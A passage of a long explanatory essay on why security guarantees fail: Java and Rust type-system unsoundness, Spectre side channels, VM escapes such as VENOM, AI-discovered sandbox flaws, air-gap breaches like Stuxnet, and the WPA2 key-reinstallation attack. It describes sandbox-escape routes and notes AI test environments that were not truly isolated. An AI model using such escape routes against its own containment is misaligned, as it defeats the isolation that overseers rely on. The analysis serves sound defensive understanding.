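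Error-correcting memory is a fairly effective defence. It stores 72 bits for every 64 bits of data, so it can detect any one or two flipped bits in a word. Govindavajhala and Appel estimated that it would add about 3% to the price of a PC, probably more than the seller's profit, and many PCs did without it. They also warned that engineers had designed it for natural faults, and that an attacker who could flip three bits at once might get past it. They therefore recommended that computers also log errors and, after a sudden burst of them, shut down or at least stop running untrusted software.

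The soundness proofs remained valid for a computer without memory errors. But running trusted and untrusted code in the same memory had made the consequences of an error worse. An applet with its own area of memory would usually have gained little by breaking the type rules, since it could still reach only its own data. Processor side channels later exposed another weakness of shared memory, because they can leak data without breaking any type rule.

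### Evidence that could not exist

The second failure was in the language itself. In 2004 Java 5 introduced generics, which let a programmer declare a list of integers, for example, instead of a list of arbitrary objects. *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* (Amin and Tate, 2016) presented a short program that uses generics to convert a value of any type to any other type without casts, which are explicit type conversions that Java checks at run time. Java's rules had allowed such a program since generics were introduced.

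The flaw depends on *subtypes* and *wildcards*. In Java, Integer is a subtype of Number, so code that expects a number can safely receive an integer. A wildcard stands for a type that the programmer leaves unnamed. Amin and Tate declared a variable whose type contains a wildcard. They required Integer to be a subtype of the unnamed type, and the unnamed type to be a subtype of String, Java's type for text. If such a type existed, Integer would be a subtype of String, and a program could safely use an integer as text.

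No such type exists, so nobody can create an object for this variable to hold. The type checker nevertheless treats the variable as evidence that the two requirements are met, and accepts code that uses an integer as text. This would be harmless in a language without null, because the program could never obtain the object it needed to reach that code. But a Java variable for objects can always hold null instead. Amin and Tate set the variable to null, and the program reached the conversion without the evidence that was supposed to make it safe.

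Scala, another language that runs on the JVM, had a similar flaw in a different feature. A user reported it in 2008, but Scala's developers put off fixing it and nobody realized its wider significance.

Many researchers had modelled Java by then. Amin and Tate explain that none of them found the error because none of their models contained all the features involved:

| Model | Null | Generics | Wildcards |
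|---|---|---|---|
| Drossopoulou and Eisenbach | Yes | No | No |
| Nipkow and von Oheimb | Yes | No | No |
| Featherweight Java | No | No | No |
| Featherweight Generic Java | No | Yes | No |
| Wild FJ and TameFJ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Java itself since 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The early models included null, but Java did not yet have generics. Featherweight Java, published in 2001, reduced the language to a small core so that researchers could add one new feature at a time and prove the result sound. It left out null, and researchers who later added generics and wildcards concentrated on the new feature and did not put null back. According to Amin and Tate, machine-checked proofs would not have helped, because the computer would have checked the same incomplete model. Drossopoulou and Eisenbach had warned almost twenty years earlier that features well understood separately might have unexpected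 effects together.

Researchers did not have time to model all of Java's many features, and nothing marked null as dangerous. Amin and Tate defend small models as useful, and they discovered the flaw through one, by looking for a step in a soundness proof for the core of Scala that would fail once null was allowed. They suggest that researchers who publish a small model should list the missing features most likely to invalidate its results, which for Featherweight Java would have included null. They admit that this advice may be hindsight.

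### What the virtual machine caught

Amin and Tate's program stopped with an error when it tried to use an integer as text. Because the JVM does not support generics directly, the compiler removes them and inserts run-time type checks where needed, and one of those checks caught the false conversion. The flaw was in the language's rules, and the examples do not show that the JVM is unsound. Amin and Tate leave open whether the flaw could cause harm indirectly.

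Tate's *Java is Unsound* attributes this outcome to "good luck". Sun kept the checks so that new code would work with code written before 2004, which had no generics. If Sun had given up that compatibility, or had built generics into the JVM, the checks would have been missing, and an attacker could have gained direct access to memory and run arbitrary code.

The explanation is partly luck and partly design. Sun's designers had assumed from the start that an attacker might use a hostile compiler, so they made the JVM check incoming bytecode for itself. A mistake in the compiler's rules could get an applet past the verifier only if the JVM had the same mistake, and by luck it did not.

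Some programmers objected that nobody would write such strange code. Tate answers that soundness is a security guarantee, so it matters only whether a malicious programmer *can* write it. Others found that their compiler rejected the example. Amin and Tate had seen this too, and call it an accident of the order in which those compilers try to solve the constraints. The same compilers accepted a slightly different program with the same flaw. In 2016 the Java team planned a fix. The Scala team had found related problems with no obvious common solution and decided to rely on the JVM's checks for the time being.

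### Rust and code marked "unsafe"

Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, is a newer attempt to rule out memory errors through types. It competes with C and C++, which are fast but let a program write past the end of an array or use memory it has already released. Rust's compiler prevents this by tracking which part of a program owns each piece of memory and how long other parts may use it. Rust also avoids the feature behind Java's flaw, because a value can be absent only if its type allows it.

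Some tasks, such as communicating with hardware, need operations that the compiler cannot check. Programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe" and take responsibility for them. Much of Rust's standard library contains such blocks, inside functions that ordinary "safe" code can call. The guarantee for safe code therefore depends on the compiler and on everyone who wrote the unsafe blocks it uses, which makes both part of the trusted computing base.

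RustBelt, a machine-checked proof that Ralf Jung and colleagues published in 2018, accounts for this division. It shows that programs in a model of Rust's core cannot misuse memory if they contain only safe code. It also sets out the conditions a library containing unsafe code must meet for safe programs to use it without risk, and proves that several important libraries meet them. The model leaves out some major features of the language, and the proof does not cover the compiler.

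The compiler has also had soundness bugs. Developers recorded one in 2015 that was still open in early 2024. It lets safe code keep using memory after the program has released it. The bug resembles the flaw in Java. The compiler infers from the type of a function's argument that one piece of memory will outlast another, but a program can call the function with an argument that does not guarantee this.

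Other errors come from the unsafe blocks. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI-powered scanner to find several memory-safety bugs in the standard library. Programs written entirely in safe Rust can trigger some of them. Bae traces the bugs to unsafe code that wrongly assumed that other code would not "panic" (Rust's term for stopping abruptly after an error), that functions supplied by the library's users were correct, or that the underlying system would behave as expected. Like the proofs about Java, the unsafe code depended on conditions that nothing enforced.

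These bugs refute the claim that safe Rust can never misuse memory, but such errors are still far rarer in Rust than in C and C++. The best figures come from Google's Android operating system. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Android's Rust code has about one-thousandth the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities of its C and C++ code. In 2025 these vulnerabilities fell below 20% of Android's total for the first time. Their number has also fallen, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the smaller share isn't due only to an increase in other kinds of vulnerability.

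The choice of language may not account for all of the thousandfold difference, because the comparison was not a controlled experiment. Android's Rust code is newer than much of its C and C++ code and does different jobs. *Rust in Android* also describes a memory-safety vulnerability in the Rust code, which Google caught before release.

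## Sandboxes and virtual machines

Java's designers ran strangers' code in the same memory as trusted code and relied on type checks to keep the two apart. Engineers can also confine code in a separate process, which is a running program with its own area of memory, or in a virtual machine, which behaves like a whole computer with its own operating system. All three methods have failed. The most far-reaching failure, Spectre, did not depend on a mistake in the program or the language.

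### What each method has to trust

When two programs share a process, their isolation depends entirely on the type system, the compiler and the runtime system, which is the software that supports a program while it runs. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) mentions experimental operating systems that relied on these protections alone. In Microsoft's Singularity, for example, all processes shared one area of memory, and only a memory-safe language separated them.

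Separate processes do not depend on the programming language for protection. But *Isolation and Beyond* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2019) points out that users must then trust the hardware and the operating system, which is a large and constantly changing program.

Virtual machines add another layer of isolation. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical computer, the host, into several virtual machines, or guests. Each guest has its own operating system, so a flaw in that system should expose only that guest. Cloud companies use virtual machines to separate customers who have no reason to trust each other. But these customers must all trust the processor, the hypervisor and the software that imitates disks, network cards and other devices for the guests.

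### Spectre

Fetching a value from main memory can take a processor several hundred clock cycles. If the program's next step depends on that value, a fast processor saves a checkpoint, predicts which way the program will go and carries on without waiting. If the prediction was wrong, the processor returns to the checkpoint and discards the work. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Spectre Attacks* that people had assumed these errors had no security implications, because the processor undid them.

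But the processor leaves behind any data that the discarded steps copied into the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used values. Reading a value is faster if it is in the cache, so a program that can time its reads can work out what the discarded steps used.

Suppose a program tries to read item 1,000 of a ten-item list. The language's safety check blocks the read, but the processor may already have predicted that the check would pass and read whatever was stored at that address. The processor discards the value and any later steps that used it, but if those steps used the value to decide what to fetch next, the state of the cache now depends on data that the program was never allowed to read.

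Kocher and colleagues confirmed that Spectre worked on processors from Intel and AMD and on phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. They also wrote a JavaScript program, of the kind any web page can contain, that read data from the memory of the browser process running it. A related attack, Meltdown, used a flaw in Intel chips to read the memory of the operating system's kernel. A software patch stopped Meltdown but did not help against Spectre.

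Researchers had known since 1996 that timing could reveal secrets. But attacks before Spectre revealed information only about calculations that a program actually carried out, so engineers could focus on protecting the few programs that calculated with secrets, mainly encryption software. Spectre exposes the results of steps that the processor runs speculatively and then discards. It therefore threatens everything in the process's memory, including a stored password that no program is using.

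### How a correct processor can leak

Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine at Google, explain mathematically how this can happen on a processor that meets its specification. The specification describes a computer by its *architectural state* σ, the values that programs can see in memory and registers. A real processor has a more detailed state μ, which also includes the contents of the cache and a record of past guesses. A function R maps each detailed state to the architectural state it represents. The processor is correct if, whenever the specification leads from σ to σ′, the processor goes from some μ with R(μ) = σ to some μ′ with R(μ′) = σ′.

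Many detailed states can represent the same architectural state. Take two of them, μ₀ and μ₁, that differ only in what the cache holds, so that

R(μ₀) = R(μ₁) = σ.

Suppose a program receives a secret bit and erases it. According to the specification, the program ends in σ whether the bit was 0 or 1. The processor, however, may end in μ₀ if the bit was 0 and in μ₁ if it was 1. The next read from memory takes longer in one case than in the other, so anyone who can time the read can recover the bit. The processor still meets the definition of correctness, which does not cover timing.

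The program can also be correct. It may pass every type check in a language with a valid soundness proof, because the proof covers the values that programs compute, not how long they take. The seL4 confidentiality proof also leaves out timing. Mcilroy and colleagues therefore describe Spectre as a fundamental design flaw rather than a processor bug, and they find it troubling that "top minds" overlooked it for decades.

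### Chrome's move to separate processes

According to Mcilroy and colleagues, the field had assumed for decades that language checks could stop programs in the same memory from reading each other's data. They concluded that this was false for most languages that give programs access to a clock, on most processors then in use, because a correctly typed program could read any memory in its own process. In their tests, a JavaScript program with only a coarse clock read more than 10 bytes a second. At that rate, reading a 20-character password takes about two seconds once the attacker knows where it is.

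They tried several defences in software:

- **Stopping the guesses.** Making the processor wait at every branch in the program slowed a standard JavaScript benchmark by a factor of 2.8, and one variant of the attack would have needed far more waiting than that.
- **Coarser clocks.** These delay an attacker, but a program can amplify a tiny difference in time until even a coarse clock shows it.
- **Masking.** The compiler adds arithmetic that replaces a forbidden address with a harmless one, even during a wrong guess. This cost 10% to 19% in speed, depending on how many checks it covered. The team proved that it worked in their model, but only against one of the four variants they studied.

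Masking was also easy to remove by accident. The extra arithmetic has no effect when the processor guesses correctly, so it can look like wasted work, and an optimization that a colleague added to the compiler did remove some of it. They found no workable software defence against the variant in which the processor briefly uses an out-of-date value from memory, which they write "defeats everything we could think of".

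They concluded that there were "no known comprehensive software mitigations". Google had released some of the partial defences in Chrome 64 to 67, but then switched to site isolation, which runs code from different websites in different processes. A complete defence in software would also have had to cover the millions of lines of C++ in the rest of the browser.

Spectre can only read data, so one part of the old guarantee survived. Language checks could still stop a program from changing data it had no right to change. Mark Miller drew this distinction in a reply to wingolog's *spectre and the end of langsec*, a blog post pessimistic about the future of language-based security. He was writing on behalf of Caja, a Google tool that used language checks to separate components of a single web page. Miller accepted that Spectre threatened Caja's confidentiality but said its integrity claims were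 "intact and undiminished". He added that the team had never made strong claims about confidentiality because it had no formal basis for ruling out side channels.

### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Separate processes and virtual machines still share the processor's hardware. Hunt and colleagues use a strict definition of isolation, which requires that what one program does, including how long it takes, not depend on what another program does. Separate areas of memory do not fully isolate programs by this definition. Programmers can make a program's use of memory independent of its secrets, but two general-purpose systems for doing this that Hunt and colleagues cite slowed programs by factors of more than 10.

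Kocher and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a sound solution would need new processor designs, as well as instruction sets that specify what a processor may leak. Chip makers have since added protections, but gaps remain. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published an attack called VMScape, in which a guest influences the guesses the processor makes for software on the host. They found that on all of AMD's Zen processors, including the latest generation, the component that makes these guesses cannot distinguish the host from the guest (quoted in Openwall, 2025). They found that recent Intel chips were better but still had gaps.

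Existing defences protected the host's kernel from VMScape, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300*. They did not protect the part of the hypervisor that runs as an ordinary program, such as QEMU, which imitates devices for guests. Linux developers fixed this by clearing the record of past guesses before that program resumes. The fix most slows systems that switch to the program often. Intel (2025) directed its customers to the Linux updates.

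In 2026, eight years after Spectre was disclosed, part of the protection against it still came from software that engineers adjust after each discovery. In April AMD (2026) responded to research on a method that could help an attacker exploit Spectre on any Zen processor, saying that its existing guidance, a set of software techniques, remained effective. In August The Hacker News reported an attack that can bypass defences against one form of Spectre on Intel and AMD chips. The security company Aviatrix attributes the attack to researchers at MIT and says that it worked against the default defences in Linux.

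### De Raadt's warning and VENOM

Virtual machines have also failed through ordinary programming errors. In October 2007, someone on a mailing list for the operating system OpenBSD suggested that virtualization seemed to have many security benefits. Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's leader, replied that it meant adding "another nearly full kernel, full of new bugs" to processors that protected memory poorly. He thought it deluded to expect that programmers who could not write operating systems without security holes would write virtualization layers without them. Ten years later, a FreeBSD user reposted the message and asked whether he had been right (SOUL_OF_ROOT 55, 2017, *The history show that Theo de Raadt was right about virtualization?*).

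Some evidence for his view already existed in 2007. Around that time, the SANS Internet Storm Center noted that Microsoft had just fixed a flaw that let code escape a virtual machine and reach the host, and that VMware had fixed a number of vulnerabilities in its own products. A contributor to Xen-users' *malicious paravirtualized guests* (2008), a discussion among users of the Xen hypervisor, agreed that every hypervisor has bugs but replied that not every bug is exploitable. A hypervisor can also be much smaller than an operating system, which leaves fewer places for mistakes.

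That last argument is weaker than it looks, because guests can reach more software than the hypervisor's core. In 2004 QEMU's developers added a virtual floppy disk controller. In 2015 Jason Geffner, of the security company CrowdStrike, found that part of the controller's code did not properly check the bounds of an array. A guest could use this flaw to take over the QEMU process on the host, and from there perhaps other customers' machines. CrowdStrike named it VENOM. Help Net Security's *11-year-old VM escape bug opens host machines to compromise* reported that it affected Xen, KVM (the hypervisor built into Linux) and QEMU itself, but not VMware's products or Microsoft's Hyper-V.

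By 2015 few people needed a floppy drive, but new virtual machines still came with one by default. Xen's developers had tried to disable it. Dunlap (2015), in *Xen Security Advisory 133 (CVE-2015-3456)*, explains that a separate bug in QEMU left enough of the drive working for an attacker to exploit. An administrator who read the default settings could reasonably have believed that guests had no access to the drive's code.

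De Raadt was right that virtualization layers would have security holes, but they can still improve security, depending on what they replace. Moving two customers from separate computers to virtual machines on one computer weakens the barrier between them. But if the customers' programs previously shared an operating system, separate virtual machines give an attacker an extra barrier to cross.

### Flaws that AI systems found

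In 2026 developers began to report that AI systems had found flaws of this kind, some in software written in memory-safe languages. Wasmtime, a program written in Rust, runs untrusted code in a sandbox. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports 12 security flaws, 11 of which Wasmtime's developers found with tools based on large language models. Two were critical and could let code escape from the sandbox, though neither affected the compiler version most users rely on, which produces code for Intel and AMD chips.

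One of the critical flaws was in a part of the compiler that researchers had formally verified. The developers had later changed that part without updating the model behind the proof. When they updated the model, the verification detected the flaw. The proof was valid for the earlier code, and its users had in effect assumed that the code would stay the same. The developers now plan to run the verification automatically whenever someone changes that part of the compiler.

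The team searched for three weeks and found nothing new in the third week. This may mean that few flaws remain, or that the team could not find more with these tools. Many of the flaws it did find had survived years of testing, so the second explanation is plausible.

Anthropic reported a similar result for virtual machines. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the company's model found a flaw in virtual machine software written in a memory-safe language. The flaw allowed a guest to corrupt memory on the host. The paper does not name the software. Like the errors in Rust's standard library, the flaw was in an "unsafe" operation. Carlini and colleagues consider such operations unavoidable in this kind of software.

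### Whether layers help

Many engineers would answer that sandboxes still work, since an attacker who gets through one barrier usually meets another. Several of the cases above support this. Some Xen users ran QEMU in its own small virtual machine, so VENOM gave an attacker control of only that machine. According to *Wasmtime*, an advisory from the developers of the Julia programming language, one of Wasmtime's two critical flaws was blocked by Spectre defences, which are on by default. Engineers had added those defences for a different purpose.

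Layers also make an attack harder. Anthropic's model found the flaw in the unnamed virtual machine software and could probably have used it to crash the host, but it could not build an attack that did more. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw that Anthropic had reported in Firecracker, Amazon's software for running small virtual machines. Running code on the host would have required further conditions, such as a particular configuration. The flaw affected only an optional feature and none of Amazon's own services. Anthropic's model had to combine four separate vulnerabilities to escape from a web browser.

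These examples come from published flaws, so they can't show what share of all attacks layered defenses prevent. But they include flaws that would have given an attacker control of the host, or of the whole browser, if the barrier that failed had been the only one.

Combining flaws is getting easier, however. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* explains that most flaws in Linux are of little use alone, but that the model linked two to four of them into a working attack nearly a dozen times. Carlini and colleagues also compared it with an earlier model on known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The earlier model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and the newer one did so 181 times. Barriers that worked mainly because few people had the skill or patience to get past them now offer less protection.

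Layers can also fail together if they share a flaw, the problem that Littlewood and Rushby described for reactor protection systems. Spectre is such a flaw, because language checks, processes and virtual machines all run on the same processor.

The added layers need checking as well. Firecracker comes with a program called the jailer, which Amazon describes as a second line of defence in case someone escapes from a virtual machine. In January 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the jailer that could let someone overwrite files on the host.

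Cloudflare runs small programs for many customers on shared computers, and had relied partly on a system that moves suspicious programs into their own processes. In 2026 researchers used a side channel to read a login token they had placed in another program's memory, and they called the company's process isolation "insufficient". The test involved no customer data. The Hacker News reported that Cloudflare improved the system, added two further layers of protection inside the process, and said it had found no sign of such an attack in the previous three years. This is only partly reassuring, because an attack that only reads memory may leave little evidence.

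## Air-gapped networks

Spectre and VENOM help an attacker who can already run code on the same computer as the victim. An air gap is supposed to stop attackers from getting that far, however many flaws the isolated computers contain. This claim seems to require no trust in software, and an owner can apparently check it by looking at the cables.

In October 2019, reports of a cyberattack on the Kudankulam nuclear power plant in southern India spread on social media. The plant's information officer called them false, according to Business Standard's *Kudankulam nuke plant says cyber attack 'impossible'*. He said the control systems of India's nuclear plants were "standalone", with no link to outside networks or the internet, so an attack on them "is not possible".

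Soon afterwards, the plant's owner admitted a breach. The Wire reported that India's computer emergency team had noticed it on 4 September, almost eight weeks before the denial. The infected computer belonged to an administrative network connected to the internet. The owner said that this network was isolated from the critical one and that the plant's systems were unaffected. The Washington Post's *An Indian Nuclear Power Plant Suffered a Cyberattack* also describes a breach of the administrative network without critical damage. The officer's statement about the control system may therefore have been true, but the isolation he cited could not prove that an attack was impossible.

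Others have reasoned the same way. William Lynn, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that before a 2008 breach "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated" (Council on Foreign Relations, *Foreign Affairs LIVE*). Tofino Security's *SCADA Security* quotes an engineer who said his turbine equipment was "completely isolated, so we don't need to worry". In 2011 Siemens, responding to flaws in one of its industrial controllers, suggested an air gap as one way for customers to protect themselves.

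This reasoning can fail if someone carries malicious code across the gap or if the gap does not exist.

### Gaps that were not there

In May 2011 Sean McGurk, who directed the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity centre, told a congressional subcommittee that his department had assessed hundreds of private companies' networks and had never found the network that ran the machinery separated from the office network. He said there were 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011).

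The number of connections matters because an intruder needs only one usable connection. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance of being badly protected. With 11 connections, the chance that at least one is badly protected is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10%. With 250, it is about 92%. The 1% is only an illustration, but people are unlikely to protect a connection well if they don't know it exists.

Companies volunteered for McGurk's assessments, and some called in his teams after an intrusion, so his sample was not random. He also did not say how many of the companies had believed their networks were separate, so his figures can't show how often a claimed air gap is false. Still, complete separation was at least uncommon among the companies that asked for help.

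People also disagree about what counts as an air gap. The security company ESET (2021) defines an air-gapped network as one that is physically isolated from any other network. The journalist Kim Zetter told Congress that the systems at an Iranian nuclear site were air-gapped, "meaning they were not directly connected to the internet" (Zetter, 2025, in *Fully Operational*). A control network with 11 links to an office network could meet Zetter's definition but not ESET's. Its owner could truthfully say that the controls were not directly connected to the internet, and an attacker could still enter through the office network.

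Some of these connections exist because people need them for work. ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, describes employees who were refused remote access because of a supposed air gap and, meaning no harm, set up their own, for instance with a mobile Wi-Fi hotspot. Chatham House's 2015 study *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities* calls it a myth that all nuclear facilities are air-gapped. It found that a number of them had virtual private networks, which allow remote connections over the internet, sometimes without the operators' knowledge. Contractors had installed some of these connections and then forgotten them or never documented them. The same mistake recurred in 2026, when supposedly isolated environments for testing AI systems turned out to have an open or indirect path to the internet.

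Even an owner who believes its networks are separated may not want to rely on that separation. In May 2021, criminals infected computers at Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The company supplies 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. It said that its office and control networks were segmented, which is a weaker claim than saying they were air-gapped. But its chief executive feared that the ransomware would reach the controls, so he shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline for nearly a week. Zetter infers that the company was less sure of the separation than it said.

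### Is the industrial air gap a myth?

Eric Byres, a control engineer and security specialist, argued in Communications of the ACM in 2013 that true air gaps do not exist in industrial control. A factory can unplug the cable to its office network, but it still needs software updates, corrected control programs from a consultant and new recipes from the laboratory. Staff bring these in on a memory stick or a laptop, which Byres considers harder to manage than a network connection and just as easy to infect.

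Byres also pointed out that the major vendors' engineering manuals do not mention air gaps. Siemens had removed its own recommendation within a few months, and its director of industrial security services had told customers to "forget the myth of the air gap". Byres allowed exceptions for trivial systems, such as the thermostat in his house, and perhaps for extremely dangerous ones, such as the controls of a nuclear reactor.

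Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011), an earlier reply to Byres, argued that the most sensitive control systems still use real air gaps. For the others, it recommended one-way gateways, which let data out of a control network but nothing in. Both men had a commercial interest in the debate. An employee of Waterfall Security Solutions, which makes such gateways, wrote the reply, and Byres was chief technology officer of Tofino Security, an industrial security company.

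Much of this disagreement comes from how "air gap" is defined. Byres counts a memory stick as a connection to the outside world, so for him any system that receives updates has no air gap. If the term means only that there is no network connection, many of these systems are air-gapped, and staff carry data across the gap. The narrower definition is more useful because it separates two failures that need different remedies. An owner who has overlooked a network connection needs to find and remove it, but that won't help an owner whose gap is real, because the danger comes from the drives that staff bring in.

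A one-way gateway solves only part of Byres's problem. It lets managers see production figures without giving an attacker a way in through the same link. But staff still need another way to bring in updates, control programs and recipes.

### What people carried across

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The drive carried Agent.btz, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers), which spread through both unclassified and classified networks. *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010) called this the most significant breach of US military computers ever. Lynn said in his talk that the drive had been used to move data from the unclassified networks to the classified ones.

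Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that some of the people who had worked to contain the worm were not convinced. The worm was a variant of an older one that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk. Lynn stood by his account but would not give details of the evidence.

Nobody could say how much information, if any, had got out. The classified networks were not completely isolated, but they had only "the thinnest of connections" to the public internet, so the worm would have had difficulty sending anything to its makers. Removing it still took the Pentagon nearly 14 months. The military banned removable drives, which much ordinary work had depended on, from November 2008 to February 2010.

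Stuxnet, a program built to sabotage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran, did far more damage. Zetter reports that the air gap made the plant difficult to reach and that the attackers needed an insider to carry the code in. Experts believe Stuxnet first arrived in late 2007. It interfered with the centrifuges' valves and, in a later version, their speed, while showing the engineers normal readings it had recorded earlier.

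Stuxnet sabotaged the centrifuges on a built-in schedule, so the attackers did not need a live connection to direct it. The engineers knew something was wrong but could not find the cause. Stuxnet remained undetected until 2010, when its makers gave it so many ways to spread that it turned up on computers far from Natanz.

Spying on an isolated network is harder than sabotaging it, because spies must get data out as well as malicious programs in. GoldenJackal, a group that steals government secrets, did this with USB drives that staff moved between internet-connected and isolated computers. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019 and on a government organization in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap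 malware attack* lists documents, images and encryption keys among the files the programs collected.

In the 2008 breach and the GoldenJackal attacks, the attackers used a route that staff already relied on for their work, so the victims did not need to make an unauthorized connection. The same pattern recurs in other kinds of system.

### ESET's survey

ESET tried to compare every publicly known malware framework designed for air-gapped networks. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together. To be included, it had to provide a hidden, offline way of passing data between an isolated computer and the attacker, either in both directions or only outwards. The survey therefore excludes intrusions through a forgotten internet connection, because a network with such a connection is not air-gapped.

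ESET counted 17 malware frameworks over about 15 years, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap, attacked Windows computers, and were designed for some form of spying. Even Stuxnet, whose main purpose was sabotage, collected information about engineering projects.

Most of the frameworks let attackers work entirely from a distance by first infecting an internet-connected computer, which then infected any USB drive plugged into it. A few appear to have needed someone on site to prepare the drive and collect the results. About half could only send data out, so once they were inside the network, their makers could not update them or give them new instructions.

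ESET attributes all 17 to "advanced persistent threat" groups, a term for skilled and patient attackers who usually work for a state or with its support. Identifying the particular group was harder. SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* gives the breakdown:

| Attribution | Number | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to a named group with high confidence | 7 | Retro, Ramsay, USBStealer, USBFerry, Fanny, USBCulprit, PlugX |
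| Unclear or disputed | 7 | Flame, miniFlame, Gauss, Agent.btz, ProjectSauron, Stuxnet, USBThief |
| Known only from leaked documents | 3 | Brutal Kangaroo, Emotional Simian, EZCheese |

Later discoveries fit the same description. GoldenJackal used two separate toolsets that were not among the 17. In December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered a third, which it attributes to a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) reports that this toolset also used removable drives to pass commands and data between connected and isolated computers. These three bring the total to at least 20.

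Researchers regularly show in the laboratory that isolated computers can leak data through sound, light or radio waves. This work attracts a lot of attention, but ESET knew of no publicly documented attack that had used such a method. ESET therefore advises organizations to deal with USB drives first. They can remove or disable USB ports wherever possible, clean every drive before use and stop computers from running programs stored on drives.

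### How much protection a gap gives

ESET says an air gap adds protection but "is not a silver bullet". The best argument for air gaps is that crossing one takes substantial resources. As of 2024, ESET knew of no framework for crossing air gaps that came from anyone but an advanced persistent threat group. Stuxnet's makers needed an insider, and they tested their program on centrifuges built to match Iran's. By contrast, Zetter describes a researcher who scanned the internet in 2013 and found 30,000 systems that anyone could enter without a password, including two hydroelectric plants in New York.

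An air gap also limits attackers after they get in. Each time they want to receive data or send a new command, they have to wait for someone to carry a drive across. About half of the frameworks in ESET's survey didn't let attackers send commands at all.

But these conclusions are based only on known attacks. Security companies find much new malware through automatic reports from their products, which isolated computers do not send. The oldest framework in the survey, USBStealer, dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. Most frameworks seemed to become inactive soon after they were exposed. Their makers may have abandoned them, or the security software on the isolated computers may have been too out of date to recognize them.

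The count of 17 is therefore a minimum. The missing cases do less to weaken the claim that air gaps keep ordinary criminals out, because much computer crime is obvious to its victims. Ransomware attackers, for example, have to tell victims about the attack to collect any money. If criminals often crossed air gaps, some victims would probably have noticed.

Agent.btz is a more serious problem for the argument from cost. If the doubters at the Pentagon were right, an unremarkable worm got into classified networks without a spy agency directing it there. A careless person with a flash drive may be enough to get malicious code into an isolated network, though stealing secrets from it may take a state's resources. The code alone could disrupt the network, as the 14-month clean-up of Agent.btz showed.

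An air gap can also weaken the systems behind it. In Automation World's *Unicorns & Air Gaps* (2013), Byres says that vendors use the supposedly "invincible" gap to excuse flaws in their products, and that factory managers use it to justify weak security policies. When he asked the engineer with the isolated turbines how he installed security updates, the engineer said he didn't.

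## Security proofs for Wi-Fi, encryption and verified software

Researchers have broken a Wi-Fi protocol and an international encryption standard that both had security proofs, and they have found serious bugs in software whose makers advertised it as formally verified. A mathematical proof should spare users from having to hope, as they do with a sandbox or an air gap, that the designers thought of every way through.

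### Wi-Fi and the reinstalled key

WPA2 was the usual protection for Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, the device at the other end of the radio link. In this "4-way handshake", each device contributes a random number, and both combine the numbers with a secret they already share to produce a new key for the session.

Because earlier wireless protocols had failed, He, Sundararajan and colleagues set out to prove the new one correct in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005). They proved each part of the protocol separately and wrote that the proof held for "a variety of failure recovery strategies". For more than a decade, nobody published an attack on the handshake. Then, in 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven in Belgium showed that an attacker could read traffic that WPA2 should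 have protected.

In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a talk to the industry group that certifies Wi-Fi products, Vanhoef (2017) explained that the 2005 proof was about the secrecy of the session key. The attack exploits how a device uses that key after the two sides have agreed on it, and does not reveal the key itself.

The device installs the key by handing it to the component that encrypts its data. That component encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and a packet number. The packet number goes up by one each time, so every packet gets a different stream. Installing a key sets the number back to its starting value. Because radio messages often get lost, the standard lets the access point repeat one of the handshake messages. Devices responded to the repeat by installing the same key again, so the packet numbers started over and the devices reused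 the same streams.

Write P₁ and P₂ for two packets, S for the stream and ⊕ for the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If a device encrypts both packets with S, an eavesdropper sees

C₁ = P₁ ⊕ S and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ S, and can compute C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

The stream has dropped out, so anyone who can guess one packet can read the other without knowing the key.

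The encryption method also had a security proof, which assumed that no packet number is ever used twice with the same key. The handshake proof ended once both sides held a secret key. Nobody had proved that the handshake would install each key only once, so the two proofs, though correct, did not guarantee a secure network.

Resending a lost message is a way of recovering from a failure, so someone who read the 2005 abstract could reasonably have thought that the proof covered this case. It did cover the secrecy of the key. But the model had no step in which a device installs a key, so the proof could not cover the effects of installing the same key twice. The 2005 theorem remained true, and the flaw was fixed by making devices refuse to reinstall a key they were already using.

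### OCB2 and the condition nobody checked

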